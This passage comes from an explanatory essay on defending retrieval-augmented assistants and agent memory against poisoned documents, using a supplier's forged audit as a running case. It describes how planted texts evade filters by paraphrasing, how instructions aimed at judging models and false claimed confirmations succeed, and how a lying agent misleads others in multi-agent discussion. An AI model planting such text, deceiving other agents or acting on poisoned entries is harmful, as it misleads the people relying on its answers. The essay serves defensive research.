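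The recommended set-up relies mostly on the first two checks. With GPT-3.5-turbo and five planted texts per question, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the overlap check, which alone lowered the rate to 4% on Natural Questions. The check works because PoisonedRAG copies the question into the planted text.

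An attacker who knows only that such a filter exists can evade this check by paraphrasing the question, with almost no loss in ranking. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the 5 paraphrased texts still reached the top 50, and the overlap check removed only 0.01 documents per question. The attack's success rate against the first two checks rose from 3% to 32%, and it reached 44% on HotpotQA.

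Adding the consistency check to every question lowered the 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16–19 seconds per question to a process that otherwise took about 0.35 seconds.

The consistency check depends on the model already knowing the answer. Bin Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it made no judgement on any of them. It would also be unable to judge a private supplier's audit. Its exception for genuine updates could help an attack such as CorruptRAG, whose texts claim that an update has taken place, but the tests did not include that attack.

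The position check's designers expected it to work because text tuned to one embedding model would stand out in another. But when they used the retriever's own model for both steps, the success rate on Natural Questions was 33% instead of 32%, so the check did not work for that reason. They report this as a negative result about their design.

When the retriever fetched only five documents, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering being unreliable with so few documents. Another likely cause is that five planted texts can fill all five places, leaving no genuine documents to keep. In the main tests, the same five texts made up at most a tenth of the 50 documents. The paper also describes attackers who know the second embedding model or the exact cutoffs, but leaves them for future work.

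### One vote per document

Xiang and colleagues introduced RobustRAG in 2024 to limit how much any single document can influence an answer. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system then collects keywords from these answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. A persuasive document can therefore corrupt the answer based on it, but can't affect the answers based on other documents.

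A simple vote shows how this can produce a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack of a given size can change the result. Suppose n₁ documents support the leading answer and n₂ support the runner-up. An attacker who replaces b documents can at most take b votes from the leader and give them to the runner-up. The leader still wins if:

n₁ − b > n₂ + b, or b < (n₁ − n₂)/2

For ten documents, this gives:

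| Votes before the attack | Replacements the vote can withstand |
|---|---|
| 10 correct | 4 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong, 2 with no answer | 2 |
| 4 correct, 6 with no answer | 1 |
| 1 correct, 9 with no answer | 0 |

Five replacements would produce a tie in the first row. RobustRAG's own certificate must also account for the keyword step, but it too depends on a limit on how many documents the attacker controls.

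The certificate covers any text the attacker could write, even if the attacker knows the whole method, but it holds only when few enough of the retrieved passages are poisoned. PoisonedRAG usually filled nearly all of the top five places, well beyond what a majority vote can withstand. The certificate also shows only that poisoned text won't change the answer, which may have been wrong from the start.

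Answering from each file separately also makes it harder to combine facts. One file may say which factory makes a part, and another may contain that factory's audit result, but neither file alone can answer a question about the part's safety. HotpotQA tests systems on questions of this type. In experiments with three models and no attack, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that RobustRAG lowered the share of correct HotpotQA answers from 71–76% to 55–57%.

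Results for RobustRAG vary too much between laboratories to compare safely. In the main test by Bin Munir and colleagues, it answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. A smaller run with the same setting gave 53%, and a different threshold gave 67%. The team could not explain the gap between 5% and 53%, and their version of RobustRAG used a simplified method to extract keywords.

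### A certificate for the documents

RAGSentinel, published in August 2026, also trusts the majority, but it compares how documents affect a separate model and doesn't count their answers:

1. It gives the separate model the question alone and records the model's internal state, h₀. It then adds one document at a time and records each new state, hᵢ. The shift hᵢ − h₀ represents the document's effect.
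2. It keeps the parts of the state that respond most, shortens unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift. What remains shows how each document differs from the rest.
3. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. A minority of outliers can't pull this point very far.
4. It scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, then passes at most half of the documents to the model that writes the answer.

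For ten documents, the theorem guarantees that the system will pass on exactly five and that none of those five will be planted. The guarantee requires that fewer than half of the ten are planted, that the genuine documents lie close together, and that the planted ones lie far enough away. It doesn't extend to a correct answer, because the five documents might omit the answer or contain an honest mistake, and the model might misread them. The company also can't check whether these conditions hold in use, because it would need to know which documents were planted.

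A short calculation shows how demanding the conditions are. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two genuine documents after the second step. If k documents include k′ planted ones, the theorem requires the centre of the genuine documents to be more than kΔ/(k − 2k′) from zero. Subtracting the average makes all the positions add up to zero. If one of ten documents is planted and lies at distance D from zero, the centre of the other nine must therefore lie at D/9:

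D/9 > (10/8) · Δ, so D > 11.25 · Δ

The theorem applies only when the planted document is more than 11 times as far from the average as the two least similar genuine documents are from each other. Real pages about the same question would have to be almost interchangeable. Because this case is extreme, the argument for using RAGSentinel rests mainly on its experiments.

### Fewer attacks, fewer correct answers

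Quan and colleagues tested several defences on the same questions with the same models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B when PoisonedRAG supplied one of the ten documents. TrustRAG is an earlier defence that scores documents for trustworthiness. Each cell gives correct answers without an attack, correct answers under attack, and the attack success rate:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
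|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 56% / 38% | 76% / 43% / 51% | 86% / 60% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% / 68% / 6% | 55% / 64% / 23% | 79% / 80% / 6% |
| TrustRAG | 81% / 80% / 9% | 71% / 67% / 19% | 89% / 89% / 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% / 68% / 3% | 61% / 60% / 6% | 72% / 71% / 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers in every column, with or without an attack. Some of the differences may be noise, since RobustRAG did better on HotpotQA under attack than without one.

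RAGSentinel's cost falls on every question, while its benefit appears only when there is an attack. If a share a of MS-MARCO questions were under attack, it would give as many correct answers as no defence when:

0.86(1 − a) + 0.60a = 0.72(1 − a) + 0.71a

Solving for a gives 0.56, so the filter increases the number of correct answers only if more than 56% of questions are under attack. The thresholds are 37% for Natural Questions and 47% for HotpotQA. The loss without an attack was largest with Llama, compared with at most 5 points with Mistral 7B and 6 with Qwen2.5 7B. A company may still accept the loss if a wrong answer chosen by an attacker would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

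RAGSentinel took about 1 second per question on Natural Questions, compared with 0.5 seconds with no defence and 3.2 seconds for RobustRAG. It became less effective as the number of planted documents grew. With Mistral, two planted documents kept the attack success rate below 14%, but with four the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though six of the ten documents were genuine.

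Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the algorithm and chose texts to get past one of its steps. The attack success rate rose only slightly, for example from 8% to as much as 11% on HotpotQA. However, these attackers couldn't query the separate model that measures the shifts. The default model is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so a real attacker might guess it and test texts against it. The paper leaves that stronger attack as an open problem.

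### Scoring sources by corroboration

A vote gives every document the same weight. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate how reliable each source is from its agreement with others, using a method called Truthful Text Summarization (TTS):

1. The system randomly splits the sources into two groups, summarises each group and breaks each summary into single claims.
2. It judges the sources in one group on the claims from the other, so no source helps to write its own test. A language model records whether each source supports a claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
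3. It scores every source against each of the others and averages the results.
4. It drops sources that score below 0.06 and writes a new summary from the rest.

The score for a pair of sources is:

score = (agreement on the same claim) − (agreement on two different claims)

The second term removes the reward for taking the same position on every claim. Two pages that contradict every claim agree with each other on each one, but their positions also match across different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

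The idea comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. The reward here is a place in the summary. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, an honest source does at least as well as any other, and better than one that ignores the evidence. The proof assumes that the other sources are informative on average and that sources' errors are independent once the truth is known.

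In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each question came with seven sources, five accurate and two false. TTS answered 72% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, compared with 25% for an ordinary summary, and 77% compared with 16% on a second collection, ClashEval. In a separate run of 300 Natural Questions items, TTS declined to answer 35, while the ordinary summary declined none. TTS used about 300,000 tokens per question, which cost roughly seven US cents.

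### When false sources support each other

Jiang and colleagues tested collusion by adding four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by simple majority agreement ranked these pages highest and produced correct answers to only 9.5% of questions. TTS scored them close to zero and answered 74% correctly. But the added pages relied on an instruction telling the judging model to record a contradiction each time. They gave no answer of their own, whereas the supplier's six pages would all give the same account.

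An idealised example shows what TTS could do with them. Suppose the claims include both versions of the audit, half from the supplier's pages and half from the auditor's report, and every source takes a position on each claim. Two supplier pages always agree on the same claim and agree on different claims half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The auditor disagrees with them on every claim and scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The averages are:

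each supplier page: (5 × 0.5 − 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.33

auditor's report: −0.5

With a cutoff of 0.06, TTS would keep all six supplier pages and discard the auditor's report, whereas an ordinary summary might have mentioned the failure. The position check in TRIS and the geometric median in RAGSentinel carry the same risk, because the auditor's report is the outlier.

Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources support a claim and one contradicts it, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the one. They suggest removing near-duplicates, then giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. But duplicate filters often miss paraphrased copies, and reputation scores have to be based on something other than agreement between sources.

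A small test with real web pages was less clear-cut than the main results. TTS raised correct answers from 46% to 66% on 43 questions, but the deceptive source's average score was 0.047, barely below the 0.049 of the lowest-scoring accurate source.

### Finding the document afterwards

If a false answer gets through, the company needs to know which document to remove. RAGForensics, a 2025 method, starts from an answer reported as wrong and uses a language model to check the fetched documents for text that promotes it. Guo's deletion test has the same aim but works less well when several planted pages agree.

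In June 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, proposed a way to find the attacker's answer before the system replies. Their detector measures how strongly each token in a document affects the model's tendency to begin an answer:

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

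Here x is the text, xᵢ is the embedding of its i-th token, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The detector collects the most influential words in each document and keeps those that recur across several documents. It then repeats the test with each of these words or phrases in place of y, and raises an alarm if this also finds recurring influential words.

Chen and colleagues compared their detector with their version of RAGForensics on PoisonedRAG, using the same small models for both. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector caught 95–99% of attacks in about 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics caught 92–96% in about 9 seconds. The detector also needed no advance knowledge of the wrong answer.

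The detector's high catch rate and low false-alarm rate come from different settings. With the setting they call balanced, it caught about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, the share of alarms that were real would be:

(0.88 × 0.001) / (0.88 × 0.001 + 0.13 × 0.999) ≈ 0.7%

Staff would have to look through about 150 alarms to find one attack. The false-alarm rate was higher, at 39%, on 17 sets in which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't distinguish honest agreement from malicious agreement.

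The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most rented commercial models. It requires a phrase to appear in at least three or four of the five fetched documents, depending on the setting, so the supplier's forged certificate would usually go undetected if it were the only document reporting a pass. RAGForensics could examine a single document, but only after someone had noticed that the answer was wrong.

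## Can records of where claims came from stop these attacks?

Filters and votes judge documents mainly by their text, which the supplier writes. Provenance records add information from outside the text, which a system needs to tell whether identical reports are copies or independent findings. Software that enforces rules based on these records can stop a forged certificate from triggering a renewal, but it is less able to stop the assistant from telling the buyer that the supplier passed.

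### What a useful record contains

A record should follow a single claim rather than a whole document, because one memo can mix the auditor's findings with the supplier's. This is what the company could have kept for the claim in the analyst's memo:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier passed its last safety audit |
| Original source | A page on an open trade site, posted by an unverified account |
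| Date | Posted on 4 May; the page gives no audit date |
| Who could edit it | Anyone with an account on the site |
| Changes on the way | An assistant summarised the page on 6 May; the analyst copied the summary into a memo on 7 May |
| Written by a model? | The summary, yes; the original page, unknown |
| Sources with a separate origin | None; nobody opened the auditor's report |
| Permitted use | Background reading, but not a renewal |

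The record shows that nobody checked the claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. It would also have shown the manager's second assistant that the memo and the trade page have the same evidence root.

Agents rarely keep such records. Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and that agents retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

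Guan's summarisation system, CAMS, already stores part of this record. For each claim, it keeps the supporting words, the document they came from and their position in that document. An ordinary program looks up the position, because models often miscount. Every sentence in the summary therefore leads to a real passage, even when the model performs badly.

That doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. The model may misread the passage or add the wrong name or date when it rewrites the claim to stand alone, and the program may find the same words in the wrong place. The CAMS record also doesn't show who could edit a document or whether two documents share an origin.

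### How much dependent reports should count

Once a system knows that several reports are related, it has to decide how much weight to give them. If every pair of reports has the same correlation r between their errors, m reports are worth:

effective number = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

The formula comes from setting two error variances equal and solving for n. If v is the variance of one report's error, the average of m such reports has an error variance of v(1 + r(m − 1))/m, and the average of n independent reports has an error variance of v/n.

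| Correlation r | 6 reports count as | 32 reports count as | The most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value r = 0.33 comes from Bara's experiment with company memos. This value holds only if the model's reading errors are independent, but the model tended to repeat them. Accounting for the repeated errors raises r to about 0.81, so 32 reports on one memo provide little more evidence than one.

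Intervals that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time did so as little as 85.0% of the time with the lower correlation, and 94.0–95.3% of the time with the higher one. Bara tried the second version only after the first had failed, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

The formula is exact only when the reports' errors follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for every report and the same correlation for every pair. It can be wrong for yes-or-no reports. In the puzzles of Shao and colleagues, each source gives three reports. If two say yes and one says no, they are worth exactly one yes, unless the reports are complete copies. Adding up the votes and applying the discount with r = 0.3 would instead give 0.63 of a yes.

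Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, applies the same discount separately to each "block" of sources with a common origin, such as one author or one earlier document. Suppose the assistant finds the supplier's six pages and the auditor's report, and starts with even odds of a pass. It treats each page as right 70% of the time and the auditor as right 95% of the time. If it counts the pages separately:

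odds(pass : fail) = (0.7/0.3)⁶ × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 8.5, or an 89% chance of a pass

If it puts the six pages in one block with r = 1:

odds(pass : fail) = (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.12, or an 11% chance of a pass

The grouping reverses the conclusion, although the documents are unchanged. Wu derived this rule but didn't test it. The system Wu measured used hand-set weights, and the paper neither estimates r nor tests a way to form the blocks. Forming them is the hard part here, because the software would have to know that one person wrote all six pages. When nobody knows how sources are related, Bara recommends conservative methods that don't assume independence.

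### Memory that keeps its origin

A claim can lose its origin when an agent summarises the supplier's PDF for its own memory. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies this and two similar routes. A trusted tool may repeat what an attacker fed into it, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, is designed to stop all three from giving a claim more authority:

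1. When the agent saves an entry, software outside the model labels it by the channel it arrived through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside document. The wording of the entry has no effect on the label.
2. Anything derived from an outside entry inherits its low trust. This includes the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that used the entry as input.
3. The agent can base a consequential action, such as a payment, on a low-trust entry only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action.
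4. The software logs each decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

Louck tested this on eight models. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-5-chat and GPT-4o-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5). The other four were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-chat. All eight are well behind the best models of late 2026. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the attacker's action, and the share of legitimate but unconfirmed actions that went ahead without asking the user:

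| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with a disguised origin | Unconfirmed legitimate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judge whether the text looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow recorded links between entries | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Control information within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow largely from the design. If the label is correct, the software refuses the action whatever the model outputs, so these tests mostly confirm that the program enforces its rule. Louck also built the tested versions of the rival defences. The one that controls information within a session treats stored memory as clean, so it was bound to fail.

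TMA-NM keeps its labels in a separate record, so it also worked with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites and merges entries. Attacks on Mem0 succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. Louck also tested TMA-NM with one part removed at a time. Removing the origin labels raised the attack success rate back to its undefended level of 22–44%, but removing the log had no effect. A log helps investigators after an attack, but software has to act on the labels to stop one.

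Louck claims that TMA-NM caused no measured loss of usefulness, which is true of legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. But TMA-NM stopped every unconfirmed action, including legitimate ones, to ask the user, as the last column shows. Louck did not measure how often two independent trusted sources exist in practice. The purchasing team has only one auditor, so it would probably have to approve every renewal by hand.

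The more serious limit is that TMA-NM protects agents' actions but not their answers. False memories still biased the agents' answers at a high rate under every defence. If the buyer asks about the audit, the assistant can still reply that the supplier passed, although it is supposed to show where the claim came from. The buyer may then approve the renewal because of that answer, and TMA-NM accepts the approval.

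A related design, in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), keeps untrusted entries apart from trusted memory until other software promotes them. Trusted memory can contain only short, structured entries with little authority, and the paper acknowledges that this may make the memory less useful.

### Tracing a claim from agent to agent

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, traced evidence roots through discussions among five agents. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. All five ran on the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok-4.5), with little or no extended reasoning.

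Two agents saw the last move. When both were honest, a majority of the agents identified the right location in 72.50% of runs. When one lied, this fell to 14.17%, not counting the liar's vote. The other witness still told the truth, and the agents mentioned both accounts about equally often. But 70.7% of statements from the remaining three agents endorsed the liar's location, while 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

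The tracing showed that the false account spread more readily than the true one. Of the agents whose first-round statements drew only on the true account, 83% had also picked up the false one by the second round. Only 38% of those that started with only the false account had picked up the true one. By the third round, most agents were drawing on both accounts, but fewer than 45% of those voted for the truth, so having the correct evidence in the discussion did not ensure a correct vote.

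Removing the lying witness didn't stop its false statement from misleading the others. In a test with GPT-5.5, one witness left before the discussion began. The others found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when that witness had said nothing useful, but their success rate was 47 percentage points lower when it had left a false statement behind.

Yan and colleagues used the trace only for measurement, and the agents never saw it. The discussion format asked the agents to check in the second round whether sources were independent, but this evidently didn't protect them. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities much rarer but didn't help the group find the truth. A company that cares most about avoiding a wrong renewal might still accept that result.

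In these cases, even a perfect trace would have shown only that two first-hand witnesses disagreed, not which one was lying.

### Labels on generated text

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that can include who made it, which tools changed it and whether a model generated it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. If the supplier profile on the trade site had content credentials, the assistant could use them to tell that a model had written it.

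The credential is attached to the file, though, not to the claim. If an analyst retypes a sentence from the profile into a memo, the memo won't carry the credential. A visible note such as "written by AI" is just as easy to leave out, and evidence laundering usually starts with that omission.

A missing label therefore reveals little unless most labels survive. Suppose that half of the documents in a collection are generated, that all of them once had labels, and that 40% of the labels survive copying. The chance that an unlabelled document is generated is then:

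(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

This is only slightly below the 50% the reader would have assumed without any labels. Programs that detect generated text also miss some of it, so they can't fully make up for missing labels. Labels could work better inside the company. If the assistant can save documents only through the company's own software, that software can label each one and carry the label over to copies.

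### Forged records, hidden links and true origins

Whoever supplies a claim can lie about where it came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates that source. A record that reaches the model as ordinary text can therefore become part of the attack. Louck tested planted entries that falsely claimed confirmation from a bank or a finance team. A model that judged the text let 12.9% of these attacks through, while TMA-NM blocked them all because it ignored any confirmation claimed in the text.

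TMA-NM still depends on the channels it trusts. In a test with three models, Louck let the attacker take over some of the trusted sources:

| What the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted source | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent trusted sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent trusted sources | 3 | 0% |
| Two linked sources, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
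| Two linked sources, counted as one | 2 | 0% |

Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and use no common source of data. A company may not be able to establish that two sources share no data. Two auditors from different firms might both rely on test results from the supplier without saying so in their reports. The record would then show two separate origins for a claim that has only one. As Bara points out, a provenance record can show the links that someone recorded, but can't prove that there are no others.

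People can also have good reasons to keep a claim's origin private. A journalist may want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either of them. Bara suggests that cryptographic methods might make this possible, but leaves it as an open problem.

A claim can be false even when the record of its origin is complete and accurate. The supplier could put its own valid signature on its forged certificate, and the record would correctly name the supplier as the source. The auditor's report could also be genuine and still contain a mistake. The buyer can use the record to see whom to ask and what to check, but someone still has to judge the evidence.

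### Who pays, and who is shut out

Recording sources takes the analyst's time but mostly benefits a manager who reads the memo months later. Without a rule or suitable software, the analyst has little reason to do it. Confirmations also take time. If an agent asked for 1,000 approvals a month and each took three minutes, staff would spend 50 hours a month on them. They might start approving requests without reading them, which would remove the protection while still taking up their time.

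A list of trusted sources takes less work, but it can exclude sources with useful information. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026), five models from 2024 checked claims with evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) or a Google search. On a collection of political claims, the models judged 21–26% correctly with Wikipedia and 38–42% with Google. Google may have done better partly because it can return a fact-checker's verdict on the same claim. The test had no attacker, so it measures how much restricting sources can reduce accuracy, but not how well it protects against attacks.

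A list of trusted sources puts small and dissenting sources at the greatest disadvantage. A new supplier with a genuine certificate may lack established partners who could confirm it. A factory worker's warning about unsafe parts would fail a rule that requires two trusted sources, even if the worker is the only person willing to speak.

A company could reduce this harm by letting a warning from a low-trust source pause a contract renewal until someone investigates, but never relying on such a source to authorise one. A competitor could still plant false warnings to cause delays, so the company would need to limit how long an unconfirmed warning can hold up a renewal.

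### Rules for an organisation

The evidence for the following rules varies widely, and no study has tested them together:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Memory writes** | |
| Label each entry by the channel it came through, and give summaries the lowest trust level of their sources | Tested by Louck, for actions only |
| Keep the labels outside the text, so that they survive when the memory system merges entries | Tested by Louck on Mem0 |
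| **Generated documents** | |
| Store the exact supporting words and their location with every claim | Tested by Guan on honest documents, where it made checking faster; untested against planted ones |
| Mark documents that a model wrote, and never count them as sources separate from the ones they used | Untested as a complete rule |
| **High-stakes decisions** | |
| Require two independent trusted sources, or a person's approval of the exact action | Tested by Louck; fails if the attacker controls enough of the sources |
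| Group sources by origin before counting them | Tested by Bara on invented memos with known origins; untested on web pages |
| Search for evidence against the claim as well as for it | Tested by Biswas and Uzuner without an attacker |
| Have the approver open the original record, not a summary | Untested |
| Let a low-trust warning pause a decision but not authorise one | Untested |

Searching for opposing evidence takes little extra work but helps only modestly. Biswas and Uzuner had a model write the opposite of each claim, then searched for both versions. When they searched Google, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, by at most 5.7 percentage points. For the purchasing team, a search for "supplier failed audit" might bring up the auditor's report that the first search ranked just below the cutoff.

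Models may also misinterpret labels on generated documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, seems to have treated a note about a shared source as a warning. A label that only names the original source might avoid this, but that is also untested.

The company doesn't need to apply every rule to every question. For a summary of industry news, a link to each source may be enough. A renewal that depends on a safety audit justifies a phone call to the auditor, using a number the company already had on file rather than one the assistant found.
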